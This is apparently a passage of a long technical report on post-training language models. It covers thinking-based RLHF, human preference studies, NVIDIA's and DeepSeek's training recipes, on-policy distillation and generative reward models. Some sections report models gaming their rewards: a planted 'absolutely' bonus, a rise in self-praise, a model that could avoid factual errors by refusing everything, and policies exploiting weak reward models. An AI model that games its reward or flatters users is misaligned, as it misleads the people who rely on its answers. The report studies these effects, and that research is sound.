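| Llama-3.1-8B base, after SFT | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 | 17.7 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, after SFT | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 | 19.7 → 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, no SFT | 9.8 → 15.6 | 47.5 → 49.0 | 16.0 → 18.0 |
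| Qwen2.5-7B base, no SFT | 23.5 → 29.0 | 50.7 → 54.0 | 16.0 → 18.0 |

Thinking raised the chat average in all six pairs. With DPO and PPO, the thinking model led in eleven of twelve pairs and tied in the other, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gains in the chat average are slightly inflated because WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, while the other two benchmarks run from 0 to 100. Putting all three on the same scale reduces the gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 8.2 points to 6.8.

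Ordinary RLHF improved chat scores more than thinking did. After SFT without plans, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a chat average of 18.5. Ordinary RLHF raised this to 35.8, about two-thirds of the way to the thinking model's 44.0. The proportion was about the same for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In some runs, the advantage of thinking also came from imitation. In those that started from base models and used SFT, the thinking versions of Llama and Qwen already led by 4.4 and 6.8 points before reinforcement learning, which narrowed the gaps to 3.3 and 3.7. Reinforcement learning widened the gap only for the Instruct models, most clearly for Llama, where it grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points.

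Thinking helped much less with following explicit instructions. IFBench has 294 prompts, so the changes in the table amount to three to nine prompts, and one of those changes is a loss. On the older IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.6 before this training, 61.2 after training without thinking, and 57.1 after training with it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which doesn't reliably detect whether an answer follows an instruction such as "do not use commas". Thinking can't fix this if the reward doesn't favour the answer that follows the instruction. Thinking also made no consistent difference on MATH-500, a set of hard maths problems.

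Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with RLMT averaged 54.1 across the chat tests and creative writing, just above the 53.2 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model. It seems unlikely that the 8-billion-parameter model was the better assistant. It trailed GPT-4o by nine points on Arena-Hard, which contains more maths and coding, and the other tests may favour the same qualities as the reward model used to train it.

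### Building an assistant without example answers

In the runs without SFT, the base model received only a short template like R1-Zero's. Before RLMT, the base models had chat averages of about −28 for Llama and −20 for Qwen. After RLMT, they scored 15.6 and 29.0, above the 10.1 and 23.1 of the official Instruct versions, which were trained in several stages on far more data.

The models trained without thinking scored 9.8 and 23.5, so ordinary RLHF was enough to match the official assistants on these tests. This is strong evidence that a preference reward can teach a base model to answer requests, even without example answers to train on. The training still depended on human feedback, because the reward model had learned from people's preferences.

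Llama trained with the shortcut also scored lower than the official assistant on IFBench (18.0 against 23.8) and on a general-knowledge test (56.2 against 70.0). The choice of algorithm mattered too. Llama's chat average was −21.1 after DPO with thinking, and Qwen's was −19.4 after PPO with thinking.

### Does reasoning learned on maths carry over?

Training a model to reason about maths does not necessarily improve its everyday answers. Bhaskar and colleagues tested four models that other developers had trained to reason mainly on mathematics and similar subjects. On WildBench, all four scored below the ordinary Instruct model of the same family. The researchers report that RLMT models lead the maths-trained ones by 10 to 25 points on average across chat and creative writing, but their scores show a wider range. Qwen2.5-7B with RLMT, the weakest of their four main models, leads one maths-trained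 model by 5 points and another by 34.

This comparison can't show how RLVR affects conversation, because three of the four models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs and all four had different training data from the RLMT models. A smaller experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained separate copies of the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, using 120 steps of reinforcement learning on chat requests, maths problems or both.

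| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat, with a reward model | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Maths, with a verifier | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Half chat, half maths | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Maths training barely affected chat performance, much as R1's RLVR stage had little effect on tests of user preference. Training on a mix of maths and chat preserved most of the gains on MATH-500 and WildBench but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval, perhaps because the mixed run included only half as much chat training.

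Adding the preference reward after maths training was less successful. RLMT raised the best maths-trained model, OpenThinker2-7B, from 37.4 to 40.5 across chat and creative writing, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 48.3 with the same method. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that running RLVR and then RLMT isn't enough to make a model good at everything, though the two models also had different training histories.

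### What the gains depend on

The choice of reward model affected chat scores several times more than thinking did. With the team's usual reward model, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.1 on chat without thinking and 35.4 with it. The averages fell to 8.8 and 14.8 with a weaker reward model, ArmoRM, and rose to 33.1 and 39.0 with a newer version of the usual one. Thinking helped in every case, but the model trained to think with ArmoRM still scored far below the models trained to answer directly with the other two. With the newer reward model and thinking, general-knowledge accuracy fell from 61.1 before reinforcement learning to 47.7.

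The choice of prompts also mattered. Replacing the real user requests with UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset with simpler prompts, lowered the thinking model's chat average from 35.4 to 32.2. Using a random sample of Tülu 3's SFT prompts instead, many of them maths problems or attempts to get around safety training, lowered it to 25.5. Cutting the number of user requests from about 8,000 to 2,000 lowered the average by only 3.3 points.

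Prompting alone didn't work. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think before answering, its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0 to 21.8. The 8B model they trained to think did depend on its reasoning traces, which averaged about 260 tokens. Cutting its thinking off before 128 tokens lowered its chat average to 27.2, below that of the model trained without thinking. Encouraging it to continue past 512 tokens raised the average to 37.5. After RLMT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's traces more often listed the user's constraints first, grouped related ideas and revised earlier parts of the plan.

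Planning may also help a model exploit its reward. In one test, the researchers added a reward bonus for answers containing the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of the thinking model's answers and 19% of the non-thinking model's, although both reached about 95% by step 100. Under the normal reward, training increased the share of answers containing self-praise by 22 percentage points with thinking and 11 without. Some of the gain in chat scores could therefore come from learning the reward model's preferences more thoroughly, especially if the models judging the tests share those preferences.

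### Writing with larger models

Bhaskar and colleagues lacked the computing power to try models of 12 billion parameters or more. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of larger models on two writing benchmarks, WritingBench and HelloBench. They tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, separate thinking and non-thinking versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 against its V3.1. Thinking raised the writing scores by only 0.2 to 0.9 points out of 100, but it raised scores on the AIME 2025 math exam by 44 to 49 points.

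To find out why, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the models' traces. On maths problems, the models often checked their results and went back to try another approach. On writing tasks, they mostly planned what to include and rarely checked or revised it. The team then built training examples in which one model drafted an answer, a judge criticised it against a rubric, and the first model rewrote the criticism as if it were its own before revising the answer. They used 3,000 of these examples for SFT, then applied reinforcement learning in which a model compared each answer with a strong reference.

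The full method raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 83.8. SFT on the complete examples reached 80.7, while SFT on the final answers alone reached 76.7, so the reflections added about four points. Reinforcement learning with the comparison reward but no new SFT examples reached 78.4, so the judge's preferences again accounted for a large part of the improvement. The traces seem to help when training teaches a model to reason about writing, which fits the RLMT results, but rubrics and model judges shaped both the training and the tests.

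### Do people prefer answers with thinking?

In one small human evaluation, Bhaskar and colleagues ranked three models' answers to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written each. They preferred the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B to the non-thinking version on 31 of the 50 prompts (62%). Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Their rankings also differed from the automatic scores. They preferred Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the non-thinking 8B model 60% of the time, but WildBench's model judge had scored the 8B model higher, 33.2 to 16.3.

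*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a much larger disagreement between human readers and model judges, this time over short stories. Seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories without knowing which models had written them. They preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o 60% to 63% of the time, depending on GPT-5's reasoning setting, but preferred R1 to DeepSeek-V3 only 43% of the time. A set of model judges, chosen because its scores agreed with human ratings of older stories, gave the reasoning model's story the higher overall score in 59 of the 60 pairs. It tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences.

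The study used different judges from those in the RLMT experiments, and it compared whole models whose training differed in more than reasoning. The readers also barely agreed with one another. In another version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the margins of error are so wide that none of the three overall results shows a clear preference. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that a model judge's preference for a reasoning model's prose indicates what readers like.

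Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, has much more evidence from ordinary use. People using its chat application sometimes see two anonymous answers to their latest message and choose one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) compares three of Anthropic's Claude models with and without thinking, after adjusting for answer length, formatting and loading time. All three scored higher without thinking, with 1,094 against 1,067 for Opus 4.1, 1,066 against 1,039 for Opus 4, and 1,075 against 1,033 for Sonnet 4. On the usual scale for such ratings, these gaps mean users would choose the version without thinking about 54% to 56% of the time.

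Without these adjustments, each Opus model shared a rank with its thinking version, and Sonnet 4 ranked only two places above its own. Users tended to favour answers that took longer to load, possibly because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Correcting for this preference could also remove some of the real benefit of thinking, since better answers may require the extra time. But correcting only for answer length also put all three thinking versions behind their non-thinking counterparts.

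Part of the reason thinking didn't help more is that few prompts were difficult. When Scale AI compared the Claude versions directly, the one with thinking won more often on difficult prompts. But coding made up only 12.4% of prompts and reasoning tasks 4.0%, while most of the rest were questions, casual chat and requests for text. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes a similar pattern when models judge answers, with thinking adding little on ordinary chat and much more on hard comparisons.

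Votes from experts show a similar pattern. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares how 139 models ranked on general prompts and on the hardest prompts from expert users, as of December 2025. The median thinking model scored 15 rating points higher on the expert prompts than on the general ones, while the median non-thinking model scored 9 points lower. There were large exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points on the expert prompts without thinking and 52 with it.

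These votes show only whether thinking before a particular answer helps, not whether a model benefits from having learned to reason. A Claude model with thinking switched off has still been through the rest of its training, and habits can pass between the two modes. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that, in a small model with both modes, a stage of RLHF mainly on answers without thinking also markedly reduced repetitive reasoning in thinking mode. But *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that, with thinking off, Qwen's newer models with both modes were less accurate on simple numerical questions than the previous generation, and suggests that adding the thinking mode may have weakened the non-thinking mode.

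## Where does human feedback come in the training of current models?

Experiments like these can show that preference rewards help, but not whether companies still use them to build assistants. Lambert says they do, and several developers have published enough about their training to check. NVIDIA, which gives the most detail, used RLHF for Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra and for Nemotron 3.5 Super, all released between December 2025 and October 2026, but at a different place in the training process each time. In the two latest models, some of the feedback reached the finished model indirectly, through a second model that NVIDIA had trained on preferences.

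### Recipes from 2024 to 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) divides the history of post-training into four periods. Until 2023, developers followed InstructGPT's sequence of SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning. In 2024, open recipes settled on SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, while closed developers ran many stages of RLHF. R1 made large-scale RLVR the centre of post-training in 2025. In 2026, several developers began to train separate specialist models and merge them into one.

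The table lists recipes by date. The entries for DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 Super are based on their developers' reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The entries for models from companies other than DeepSeek and NVIDIA are based on Lambert and Timbers. In "agentic" tasks, a model uses tools over many steps. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

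| Model | Date | Order of training | Place of preference-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | Six rounds of reward modelling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | Every round, in choosing SFT examples and in DPO |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute) | November 2024 | SFT → DPO → RLVR | Middle |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | December 2025 | SFT → DPO → RLVR | Middle |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | SFT → RLVR → RLHF → RLVR | Between two rounds of RLVR |
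| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | SFT on text → RL on text and images | Unclear |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | SFT → reasoning RL → agentic RL → general RL | Unclear, perhaps general RL |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | SFT → RLVR → RL on software engineering → RLHF | During RLVR and again at the end |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | SFT and RL for each specialist → on-policy distillation | Training of the specialists |
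| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT → RLVR → two rounds of on-policy distillation | Choice of SFT examples; training of two teachers |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | Three specialist RL runs → SFT on their traces → final RL | Unclear |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | SFT → RLVR and RLHF together → two stages of on-policy distillation | Joint RL; training of an alignment teacher |

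The developer of a model marked "unclear" may still have used preferences in training. Lambert and Timbers list Ultra's teachers for reasoning, code, mathematics and agentic tasks, but don't mention its chat teacher, which NVIDIA trained with repeated rounds of RLHF. Their equally short summaries of Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1 may omit something similar.

NVIDIA's recipes include RLHF in the strict sense, because their reward models were trained partly on human comparisons. DeepSeek-V4's training fits only the wide sense well. Its developers used a model to score open-ended tasks against written criteria, and needed few human annotations.

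The table doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lambert and Timbers's remark about closed recipes is about 2024, and their 2026 examples all come from other companies. The published recipes support Lambert's claim for some developers, but they don't show what the makers of the most widely used assistants do. Those companies have many more users to learn from, which is a reason to use feedback but doesn't show how much of it they use in training.

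Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the smaller model NVIDIA released alongside 3.5 Super, may be an exception to the claim. NVIDIA lists only SFT and RLVR when it describes Lightning's post-training, but the summary at the start of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* includes RLHF in the pipeline it presents for the two models.

### How NVIDIA moved RLHF

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA ran RLVR on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use at the same time. It had found that training on one kind of task alone often damaged other abilities beyond recovery. NVIDIA then ran RLHF, followed by a second round of RLVR.

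During RLHF, Nano's output quickly became longer, mostly in the thinking trace, although the reward model scored only the final answer. In Nemotron-Cascade, RLHF instead made the reasoning more compact. The models had different starting points, since Nano had already been through RLVR and the Cascade models came straight from SFT.

NVIDIA responded by comparing the lengths of the 16 answers it sampled for each prompt. If $\ell_i$ is the length of trace $i$, the adjustment to its reward is

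$$b_i = 0.5\,(w_i-\bar{w}),\qquad w_i = 1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w_i$ over the group. For three traces of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, the adjustments would be about +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29. The reward model scored helpfulness from 1 to 5, so these amounts matter mainly when answers are about equally good. Because the adjustments add up to zero, a hard prompt that needs long reasoning doesn't lose reward overall. NVIDIA applied the same formula to the length of the final answers and gave an extra bonus to the shortest answers of high quality. Output became about 30% less verbose during training, with no loss of accuracy.

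NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 kinds of task. It used its reward model throughout the mixed run and again in a final stage of RLHF alone, which was meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. Between the mixed run and the final stage, NVIDIA trained the model separately on software engineering, because repairing a code repository takes much longer than answering a question and would have delayed the rest of the batch. The order of training stages can therefore reflect computing constraints as well as a company's beliefs about how models learn.

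For Ultra, a much larger model with 550 billion parameters, NVIDIA moved RLHF from the main model to a separate chat model. This was one of more than ten specialist models, called teachers, that the main model was later trained to imitate. After each round of RLHF, the team tested the chat teacher on internal chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and collected new data to address them. The team could repeat this as often as it liked without retraining the main model on code or mathematics.

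NVIDIA also used RLHF in training a teacher model for instruction following and factuality. The teacher was rewarded for correct formatting, for keeping to instructions over a long conversation, and for declining to answer when it was unsure. A model can easily satisfy such rewards without being useful, for example by declining every question so that it never invents a fact. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the team added RLHF data to avoid "behavioral collapse and overfitting to training environments", and that this helped preserve helpfulness and the quality of the answers.

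Here the preference reward limits what the policy can do to satisfy the other rewards, which is a different use of human feedback from making a model pleasant to talk to. The report has no scores for the same teacher without the RLHF data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But the explanation fits the Nemotron-Cascade result, where answers got worse when the team rewarded only meeting constraints.

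Preferences affected Ultra even earlier, during SFT. To create conversations for this stage, NVIDIA sampled several answers to each prompt from Z.ai's GLM-5 and used a reward model to select the best. It then trained Ultra on the selected answers with ordinary supervised learning, so this use of preferences wouldn't appear in a list of reinforcement learning stages.

With Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA returned RLHF to the main training run. It trained the model on all the tasks together, using either a verifier or a reward model to score each answer, depending on the task. After 120 steps, it made copies of the model and trained them as specialist teachers. It trained one of these, the alignment teacher, mainly by RLHF, with some training to decline questions when uncertain and a small penalty for long reasoning. NVIDIA then merged the teachers' abilities into the 120-step model.

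NVIDIA also used RLHF to restore a model after shrinking it. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how the company cut a version of 3.5 Super from 120 to 74 billion parameters to run on a personal computer. The smaller model then went through SFT, RLHF and several kinds of agentic training. The report doesn't measure what RLHF added, but NVIDIA evidently thought it was worth repeating even though the larger model had already been through it.

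### On-policy distillation, step by step

Nemotron 3.5 Super's training merged the teachers through on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates answers and learns from a teacher model's evaluation of them.

1. The system picked a prompt and assigned it to the teacher responsible for that kind of task.
2. The student wrote an answer.
3. The teacher processed the answer, without writing one of its own, and gave a probability for each token the student had chosen.
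4. The system compared the two models' probabilities at every token.
5. An update made tokens more likely where the teacher's probability was higher and less likely where it was lower.

If $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $c_t$ is everything before it, the advantage of that token is

$$\hat{A}_t=\log \pi_T(y_t\mid c_t)-\log \pi_S(y_t\mid c_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student.

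This example uses the earlier request to explain a father's diabetes diagnosis and assumes that only three words could begin the reply. The probabilities are made up. The last column is for the second stage of distillation, which used a milder version of the formula.

| First word | Student | Teacher | Advantage, stage 1 | Advantage, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm" | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.92 | +0.26 |
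| "Diabetes" | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 | −0.16 |
| "There" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

If the student opens with "I'm", perhaps to say "I'm sorry to hear that", the advantage is $\ln(0.5/0.2)=\ln 2.5$, or about +0.92. If it opens with "Diabetes", the advantage is $\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or about −1.39. Only the word that the student writes receives an advantage. The system then repeats the calculation for each later word.

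The advantage averaged over the student's own choices is $0.2\times0.92-0.4\times1.39$, or about −0.37. Without the minus sign, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher. RLHF uses the same measure in its drift penalty, and reducing it is the only aim of distillation.

In stage 1, a word that is very unlikely under the teacher can get a very large penalty. If the teacher gave "Diabetes" a probability of 0.0001, the advantage would be −8.3. For stage 2, NVIDIA replaced the teacher's probability with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. In the original "Diabetes" example, the mixture is $0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.4=0.34$, so the advantage shrinks to $\ln(0.34/0.4)$, or −0.16. However low the teacher's probability, the advantage can't go below $\ln 0.8$, or about −0.22. NVIDIA found that this made training more stable once the student had learned from a first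 set of teachers.

Unlike SFT on a teacher's answers, this method trains the student on situations it gets into itself, including its mistakes. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't need a group of answers to compare, because a teacher can give a separate signal for each token of a single answer. For Ultra, NVIDIA sampled one answer per prompt and found no benefit in sampling more.

### How preferences pass through a teacher

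No reward model takes part in distillation, but the teacher's probabilities can convey what a reward model taught it. If RLHF with a drift penalty of weight $\beta$ reaches the best possible policy, that policy is

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before RLHF, $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and taking logarithms gives

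$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

In NVIDIA's recipe, the student starts distillation from the same model that the teachers started from. If that model also served as the reference, the left-hand side is initially the sum of the token advantages over a whole answer. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so an ideal teacher's advantages would rank the student's answers in the same order as the reward model would. The left-hand side is also the score that DPO gives an answer, apart from the factor $\beta$.

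A real teacher only approximates this ideal, and the alignment teacher was trained for other goals besides the preference reward. The student would also inherit any faults in that teacher's reward model, because it has no separate measure of what people like. Still, the formula explains why distillation can transfer more than style. It can teach the student which of its own answers are better, as preference comparisons do.

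DeepSeek and NVIDIA differ in how many tokens they use to compare the student with the teacher. NVIDIA compares the two models' probabilities only for the token the student wrote, which in the example gives +0.92, −1.39 or 0, depending on the token. DeepSeek compares the probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so it gets the full divergence of 0.37 each time. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the single-token estimate varies a great deal and often makes training unstable.

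While developing Ultra, NVIDIA tried matching the teacher's probabilities across the full vocabulary, or only for the teacher's most likely tokens. Neither improved its results, and both did worse on some agentic tests. The team suggests that when a student generates something the teacher would almost never generate, the teacher's probabilities for all the alternatives are unreliable. Since the two companies used different models and tasks, both findings could be right.

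### Why developers adopted distillation

DeepSeek built its previous model, V3.2, by training six specialist models, using supervised fine-tuning to train a single model on their outputs, and then applying reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it "entirely replaced" the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. The team says this largely avoids the performance loss that often comes from mixed reinforcement learning or from averaging several models' parameters.

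NVIDIA's explanation is that mixed training dilutes each task. Nemotron 3 Super's training used 256 prompts per step from 21 kinds of task, about 12 each on average. Adding more tasks makes them harder to balance and reduces how much each contributes to an update. A specialist's whole batch can come from one area. Its other abilities may suffer, as NVIDIA had found with Nano and Super, but this matters much less for a teacher, because the student learns from each teacher only in that teacher's subject.

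Lambert and Timbers add an organisational reason, which is that separate teams can train specialists in parallel with methods they already understand. This way of working caused a problem for Ultra, because some teams had trained their teachers on different SFT data from the student's. The student's answers were therefore unlike those the teachers had been trained on, which made the teachers' feedback less useful. NVIDIA corrected this by giving the student a brief round of SFT on the teachers' kind of data before distillation. On GDPval, a test of professional office work, the student's score rose from 28.9 to 46.7 with this warm-up, but only to 35.3 without it.

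Distillation also recovered some abilities much better than others. The next table shows Ultra's scores after RLVR and after two rounds of distillation, alongside the relevant teacher's score. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and context over several turns, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions.

| Test | After RLVR | After distillation | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
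|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge | 60.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 117% |
| IFBench | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| Avoiding invented facts | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

NVIDIA believes that distillation works best when the student can already produce the better behaviour and only needs to choose it more often. The reasoning teacher had learned new approaches from hundreds of thousands of DeepSeek-V4's solutions, which the student rarely produced on its own. If so, conversational preferences should be easy to distil, because most capable models can already write a tactful or well-organised reply.

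The evidence for that is incomplete. NVIDIA compares Ultra with its teachers on 11 tests, none of which measures which answers people prefer in chat. In the first stage of distillation for 3.5 Super, chat quality improved more slowly than agentic and reasoning performance, and the team made chat one of the main goals of the second stage.

### How much of the training comes from preferences?

In older recipes, the length of the RLHF stage gave a rough measure of its importance. Distillation makes this harder to estimate because RLHF is applied to a teacher model, and its influence on the student depends on how much of the student's training uses that teacher. NVIDIA published these shares for Nemotron 3.5 Super. The first stage had 30 steps of 512 prompts each, and the second had 40 steps of 1,024. The totals in this table are calculated from those figures.

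| Source of the signal | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment teacher | 20% | 30% | 15,360 |
| Vision tool-use teacher | 15% | 20% | 10,496 |
| Vision reasoning teacher | – | 20% | 8,192 |
| Video teacher | – | 20% | 8,192 |
| Agentic teacher | 35% | – | 5,376 |
| Reasoning teacher | 25% | – | 3,840 |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% | 4,864 |

The alignment teacher handled about 27% of the prompts, more than any other teacher. Preferences may have accounted for less than 27% of what the model learned in distillation, because every token produces a signal and agentic and reasoning answers tend to be much longer than chat replies. The frozen copy adds nothing new, but it pulls the student back if its behaviour drifts on tasks without a teacher.

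The effect of this emphasis on alignment is also hard to determine. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, 3.5 Super won 52.7% of its comparisons and the far larger Ultra won 34.3%. In Text Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between anonymous answers, the two were nearly tied after adjustment for style. 3.5 Super scored 1,420 and Ultra 1,426, well within the margin of error. Ultra led by 32 points without adjustment, and 3.5 Super led by 55 after an adjustment for factuality. The results for 3.5 Super were preliminary.

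The newer model, 3.5 Super, was worse at following instructions than Ultra, scoring 70.9 on IFBench against Ultra's 82.9. Only Ultra had a dedicated instruction-following teacher, which could explain the difference, but it also has more than four times as many parameters.

With distillation, whether the student has been through RLHF also depends partly on what counts as RLHF. 3.5 Super clearly has, since NVIDIA also used RLHF on the student before distillation. A developer that relied only on the alignment teacher could say that its student had no RLHF stage.

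### First, last or in the mix?

When preference training comes early, later stages can correct the damage it does, as they did for instruction following in Nemotron-Cascade, but they may also change the manner the model learned from it. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 also put preference training before RLVR, although they used DPO.

When RLHF comes last, no later training can weaken the qualities it adds. The developer can also keep the stage short, as DeepSeek did with R1 to limit reward hacking. But if RLHF weakens a skill the model learned through training with a verifier, no later stage will restore it. NVIDIA had a chance to restore such skills in Nano during its second round of RLVR.

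Training on a mixture avoids the choice, because every update uses both kinds of reward. NVIDIA says that training Super on all tasks together helped prevent losses in any one of them. But it is hard to choose how many chat prompts to include for each maths problem, and the best balance may change as the model improves.

Separate teachers make some of these conflicts easier to manage, but developers still have to decide the order of training. NVIDIA found that some test scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then fell, while others rose slowly. It therefore put most of the agentic and reasoning work in the first stage and gave the alignment teacher a larger share of the second. It doesn't report results from keeping the proportions the same throughout.

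None of NVIDIA's changes was a controlled comparison. Between Nano and Ultra, the company moved RLHF to a different point in training, but it also changed the model's size, training data, reward model and number of tasks. The other experiments don't settle which order is best either. The Nemotron-Cascade team published no final scores for the order it rejected, and the models that Bhaskar and colleagues compared had different training histories.

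A fair test would train three copies of one SFT model with the same prompts, verifiers, reward model and amount of computation. One copy would have RLHF first, another would have it last, and the third would have both kinds of reward mixed throughout. Researchers would need to have people judge the final answers and to repeat each run, because random variation can be large. Even then, the result might not apply to another model, since one that already reasons concisely would probably gain less from having RLHF first.

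## How much of the feedback still comes from people?

A training recipe can include an RLHF stage even if nobody compares answers while the policy is training, as was the case with InstructGPT. DeepSeek says V4 needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", while NVIDIA added newly collected preference data for the model it released in October 2026. Both companies now use judge models that write an assessment before scoring an answer. The amount of human feedback therefore depends on what those models learned from and who chose the standards they apply.

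### Four sources of judgement

| Source of the judgement | Example | Where people's choices enter |
|---|---|---|
| People compare answers | InstructGPT's contractors | Hiring, instructions and choice of prompts |
| A model imitates people's comparisons | Nemotron-Cascade's reward model | The comparisons it learned from |
| A model applies written principles or a rubric | DeepSeek-V4 | The wording and weight of the criteria, and any labels used to train the judge |
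| A developer builds pairs without judging them | Olmo 3 | The choice of models and prompts |

People can't score answers fast enough to train a policy directly. A full training run in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) needed scores for at least 1.2 million answers. A reward model can score that many, but it has to infer why people preferred the answers they did.

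A model can instead compare answers using principles that people have written, which researchers call reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic published the best-known early version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to a short list of principles, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers for harmlessness using the principles, and those comparisons helped train the reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness. A rubric works in a similar way but can be specific to one request.

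A model judge needs some standard, even when nobody writes principles specifically for it. For R1's helpfulness reward, that standard came from Arena-Hard's judging instructions, which people wrote.

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute paired answers from a stronger and a weaker model and treated the stronger model's answer as the preferred one. This needs no judge because the developer assumes that the better model usually writes the better answer. That assumption can be wrong for many pairs and still be useful on average. People's preferences can still enter through the stronger model's manner, as they do when a model imitates another assistant, even though nobody has asked whether users like that manner.

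### Preferences as an answer key

A generative reward model has to learn to write assessments that lead to good verdicts. RLVR can train it to do this by treating the preference already recorded for each example in the preference data as the correct answer, and reinforcing whatever reasoning leads the model to agree with it.

For judges that score a single answer from 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues used the reward

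$$r(s,\hat{s})=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81} & \text{if the judge gives a valid score,}\\[2ex] -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the recorded score, $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and 81 is the square of the largest possible error. If the recorded score is 7, a verdict of 5 earns about 0.95 and a verdict of 1 earns about 0.56. For judges that choose between two answers, a valid verdict earned 1 for matching the recorded choice and 0 for missing it.

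The verifier here checks whether the judge agrees with the label, not whether the label is right. A developer can use the same method with labels from people or another model, so a reader can't tell from the phrase "trained with RLVR" how much human feedback a judge has had.

NVIDIA trains its generative reward models this way to predict preferences. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it built the reward model on Ultra itself after supervised fine-tuning, because larger policies had increasingly exploited weaker reward models. Given a conversation and two answers, the reward model predicts a score for each answer and another score that ranks them.

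A developer can also give the judge principles to follow, such as preferring the answer that admits uncertainty. The judge then predicts all three scores for each principle before reaching an overall verdict. Without principles, it judges general helpfulness and quality. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* explains that the principles let the team target weaknesses between rounds of RLHF without retraining the reward model. For example, a developer who notices that the policy flatters users can add a principle against flattery instead of collecting thousands of comparisons that penalise it.

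For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA based the reward more directly on the written criteria. The judge for Ultra's chat teacher had compared the policy's answers with one another and given its own overall scores. The new judge compared each answer with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B and scored it on each criterion, and the reward was the mean of those scores.

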